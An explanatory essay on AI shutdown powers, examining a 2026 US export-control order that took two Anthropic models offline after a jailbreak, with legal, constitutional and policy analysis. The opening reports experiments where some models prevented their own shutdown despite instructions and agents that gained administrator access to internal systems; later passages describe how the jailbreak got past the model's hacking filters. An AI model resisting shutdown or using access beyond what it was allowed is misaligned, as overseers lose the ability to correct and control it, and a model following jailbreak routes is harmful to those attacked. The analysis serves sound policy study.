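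The first assumption fits today's models least. Developers often reward models for finishing a task, and don't build them to maximise a person's interests while remaining uncertain what those interests are. A system whose main goal is to finish a task has a reason to avoid being stopped. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* describes experiments in which some OpenAI models prevented their own shutdown even after clear instructions to allow it.

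People might still be able to stop such a model. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the leading arguments for a catastrophe of this kind need substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that some proposed technical solutions make models perform much worse. Scepticism about the catastrophe is reasonable, since a model that wants to continue must also be able to defeat the people running its servers. But developers shouldn't rely on a model's cooperation when they can prevent it from accessing the shutdown controls. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to parts of the company's internal systems, so a shutdown tool on those systems might not have been safe from them.

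### What does stopping a model cost?

A shutdown largely harms people who had nothing to do with the problem. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that it could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. In the earlier hospital example, patients who use the chatbot before surgery could go back to leaflets and a telephone line. A mobile operator that relied on the same model to reroute calls around broken equipment would have more difficulty, especially if it no longer employed people who could do the job by hand.

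An older model is the obvious fallback, but the developer needs spare chips to run it. The software firm must also have tested the chatbot with the older model, since the two models can respond differently to the same instructions. The older model may also share the fault that caused the shutdown, because developers often train successive models on similar data. Another company's model is less likely to have the same fault, but switching to it takes more preparation.

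*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for more research on how to hand over to backup systems after a shutdown and how to isolate the faulty part of a system while its critical functions keep running. Until those methods improve, developers should try the narrowest shutdown that might work. For example, suspending one gang's accounts doesn't interrupt a hospital's use of the same model.

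CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls a compulsory switch a deliberately built vulnerability. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 US government encryption device that guaranteed access for officials, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The article argues that a switch for AI would likewise attract attackers, who could use it to disrupt banks, power grids and water systems. It adds that foreign governments would hesitate to depend on American AI that Washington could order shut down.

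The bill's sponsors say switches are necessary because AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", according to *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), which opposes the bill. That reason doesn't address the worry about attackers. Supporters of controls in chips have come closer to addressing it. A second report from CNAS (December 2024) acknowledged the Clipper Chip's failings and contrasted it with a security component that ensures a device runs only legitimate software. The report also recommended more government funding for hardware security research.

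The argument that a shutdown requirement would create a vulnerability is weaker than it sounds for hosted models, because developers can already turn off their services, as Anthropic did in June. An attacker who takes over a developer's systems can probably do so too, and foreign customers already face the same risk. A law could still increase the risk if it led companies to build a single control panel that stops everything in seconds. Companies could reduce that danger by requiring two people to approve a broad shutdown and by keeping the controls on a separate network.

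The critics are right about chips, because a licence system would create a new way to stop computers, and a single stolen key could affect machines all over the world. CyberScoop would prefer compulsory testing, stronger security rules and clear liability. These measures would make incidents rarer, but a developer would still need a way to stop one that had begun.

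## Who may lawfully order a shutdown?

No federal statute in the United States expressly lets an official shut down an AI model. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market under Article 93 of the AI Act, and Chinese regulators can suspend a public chatbot. Governments have also used laws written for other purposes. In 2023, an order from Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In June 2026, the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

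### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Both were versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday to raise concerns about both models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

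Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cited a person close to the company as saying it had 90 minutes to comply.

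The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore turned both models off for everyone, including American customers, and left its older models running.

On 26 June, Lutnick let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

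### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's fullest public account. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials how to get from the consumer model to the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

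Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. Its later account added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned.

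Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. All eight models tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from China, where a domestic model already had it.

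Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the filters used before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

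The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. Officials still had some reason to worry on 12 June, because one way past the filters might have led to others, and nobody could rule that out in an afternoon. The two accounts of Amodei's refusal can both be true, since officials may have asked him to withdraw the model without giving him the details he needed to judge the request.

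The parties also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's launch. According to Lawfare, an official told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to delay its new models.

### What changed before the government lifted the controls?

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't cover other techniques. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

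According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three broader commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

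The promises about future releases look like the terms of a licence and had little to do with a fault in Fable 5. The department could enforce them because it reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order.

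### The probable legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. A company usually checks a published list to see whether it needs a licence. A Biden-era rule would have added some model weights to that list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

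The department instead used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to have a licence from then on. It has often sent such letters to stop chip makers supplying particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The method is fast because it needs no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had to review the Anthropic letter (S&P Global, 2026).

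The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department applied it to every foreign national, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. This ground seems far too narrow for an order that also covers users such as a Canadian hospital.

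The other ground is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies.

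Even if one of these grounds holds, the department can require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. Sending a copy of the weights to a server in Toronto is clearly an export. The "deemed export" rule also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opened the weights at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, that would probably count as an export to India.

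Most users never come near the weights. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, and the model stays on Anthropic's or its cloud partner's servers. Lawyers have several reasons to doubt that this is an export:

- BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. They were still on its website in June.
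- BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.
- The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.
- In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. If BIS already had that power, it would not need the bill.

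The last point is weaker than the others, since Congress sometimes passes a law simply to remove doubt.

The department's supporters could reply that access gives away the technology bit by bit, because foreign companies can distil a model from its answers. *Harvard Law Review* responds by citing the rule on object code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make model access one.

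Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that would help a foreign government mount a cyberattack might fit that definition, and the answer certainly leaves the country. But this argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and would have barred the person in Toronto even from asking for a recipe.

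Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. The case for the order looks strong for people who can access the weights, arguable for answers that contain attack tools, and weak for everyone else.

### Why no court decided the question

Legion LegalTech, an affected American customer with staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its own product, and that the government had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

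Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating.

Suing would have been difficult in any case. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that the department broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority, but not that the decision was merely unreasonable. An 18-day order will also usually end before a court can give a full judgment, so the department could send another letter without a court having tested its legal theory.

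### What the order did to users, defenders and trust

Foreign users waited longest for the models. Between 26 and 30 June, only approved American institutions, including their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the order "baffling". Legion alleged that losing its Canadian teams' access to the model had significantly harmed its business.

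The suspension deprived security teams of a tool for finding flaws before criminals could. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the halt would cut short an early period of experimentation.

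Anthropic's own tests suggest that the damage to routine work was limited, because other models could do the tasks in Amazon's report. The main loss was in harder work that defenders needed Mythos to do. None of these sources estimates how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

Foreign politicians quickly warned about relying on American suppliers. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Law firms began telling customers to plan for a repeat, and Spencer Fane advised them to make suppliers show they could switch to another model. These reactions are good evidence of worry, but they don't show that customers have left.

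The order also conflicted with the government's policy as a customer. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had required national-security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depended on without the government's approval. Allied governments also need assurance that the AI systems they depend on won't be disabled without their approval, and the United States had shown that it could cut them off without warning.

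### Objections under the US Constitution

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to be heard. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could act "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The government's best reply is that it may act first in a real emergency if it offers a prompt hearing afterwards. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt strip mining immediately when it endangered the public. That law set specific criteria, and a mine's owner could request temporary relief and get a decision within five days. Lutnick's letter offered Anthropic nothing comparable, so the need to act quickly would not by itself answer the objection.

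Customers have a weaker due-process claim than the developer. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew their home's certification, because the withdrawal harmed them only indirectly. A court might view Legion's position the same way.

The order also raises a First Amendment problem. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case about export rules for encryption software. Users could also argue that the order stopped them from receiving information. Foreigners abroad generally can't rely on the First Amendment, but Americans lost access too. The government would reply that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. That is true but not very persuasive, because the company had 90 minutes and no way to sort its users.

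The government could also point to the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025. Citing national security, the court upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, despite the effect on 170 million American users. But Congress had passed that law specifically to require a sale or a ban, and the law gave the company 270 days to find a buyer and allowed it to bring a challenge in court.

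The government may not use a shutdown to punish a critic. People were bound to suspect this in June because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Earlier in the year, the administration had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the evidence for those actions "slim". The judge wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted by Dent (2026) in *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*.

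A divided appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of a parallel designation under a different law. It found in September that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Judges may therefore defer heavily to the government even when its dispute with a company is public and bitter.

The evidence on whether the June order was retaliation is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the government lifted the order within three weeks, after a specific fix. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that same month, which suggests officials were worried about hacking ability more generally.

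A developer would probably not win compensation for a taking of its property after so short a shutdown. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The claim would be stronger if an order lasted for most of a model's commercial life, which may be only a year.

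### When should a government be able to act?

On 10 June, two days before the order against two of Anthropic's models, Amodei published an essay proposing that the government be able to block a model's release if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks". He also proposed protection against political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic repeated that it wanted a power based on statute and technical facts. A predictable process would benefit the company, but it would also benefit its rivals and customers.

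Such a law needs a stated trigger, because almost every model can be jailbroken to some degree. Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks on four points:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
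- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others can find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique was narrow. It might score higher on the third, since it involved a simple request. A law could allow an emergency order only when the added ability is large and an attack is likely soon. The government should set the thresholds for such an order itself, because the companies drafting the scale would be subject to the orders.

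Officials should also have to put their evidence in writing and compare the model with others already on the market. Anthropic's test of eight models is the comparison the government needed. CAISI could run such a test in the first days of an order, or before one if the danger is less immediate. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, a judge and the developer's staff with security clearances could see it.

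The June order also didn't fit the danger well. The jailbreak would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a ban based on nationality would have left part of the threat in place even if Anthropic had been able to apply it. The department based the ban on nationality because export law deals with foreigners. A law written for AI could require officials to try narrower measures first, such as blocking the jailbreak or limiting hacking-related requests to vetted users, unless those would clearly be too slow.

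### Who should decide?

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, are more sceptical of the current proposals and warn that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would stop and when. Public pressure to act is considerable, and in a poll they cite, half of American adults said AI development should pause.

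The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that the summer's break-ins by AI models would have been felonies if a person had committed them. That is a good reason to have an emergency power, but it doesn't settle who should hold it. Lieu also signed the letter that asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria and the name of whoever would decide when to restore access.

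A cabinet secretary can act quickly and see classified intelligence, but serves at the president's pleasure, so a shutdown order could reflect a political grievance rather than a safety finding. In June, one administration official described the mood by telling Axios that Anthropic "screwed us". Congress could create an independent commission instead, but the Supreme Court has made it harder to protect the heads of such bodies from dismissal. A more reliable safeguard would be to let a secretary act alone for a few days and then require a judge's approval. American law already does this for emergency intelligence surveillance, where the attorney general must apply to a special court within seven days.

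Aviation shows how an established emergency power can work. On 13 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes in five months killed 346 people. Its published order cited evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that the crashes might share a cause. The order covered only the MAX, so older 737s kept flying. The FAA let the MAX return in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the agency set new pilot training requirements.

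The FAA can also suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and can pause the suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines, but the department that issued the order would review it. Sending requests for review to another body would be a simple improvement.

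Even aviation's system is not free of politics, since President Trump announced the 2019 grounding of the 737 MAX himself. The case also shows the danger of waiting for strong evidence. The second crash killed 157 people while the FAA still considered the aircraft safe to fly, and China and the EU then grounded it before the United States did. An AI regulator would face a harder choice because it would have no accident to investigate before the first disaster. It should therefore be able to act on less evidence than the FAA had, provided the order lasts only a short time and someone independent reviews it quickly.

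Boeing, not the government, compensated airlines for the MAX grounding. The same approach makes sense when a model is dangerous, because taxpayers shouldn't insure a developer against its own faults. The case for government compensation is stronger when the order was a mistake. An 18-day shutdown would cost a company about $250 million in sales if the model brought in a quarter of its $20 billion annual revenue. But automatically compensating every mistake could make officials too hesitant in a real emergency. Congress could instead limit payment to cases where a court finds that the government had no reasonable basis for its order, and let customers like Legion claim a share.
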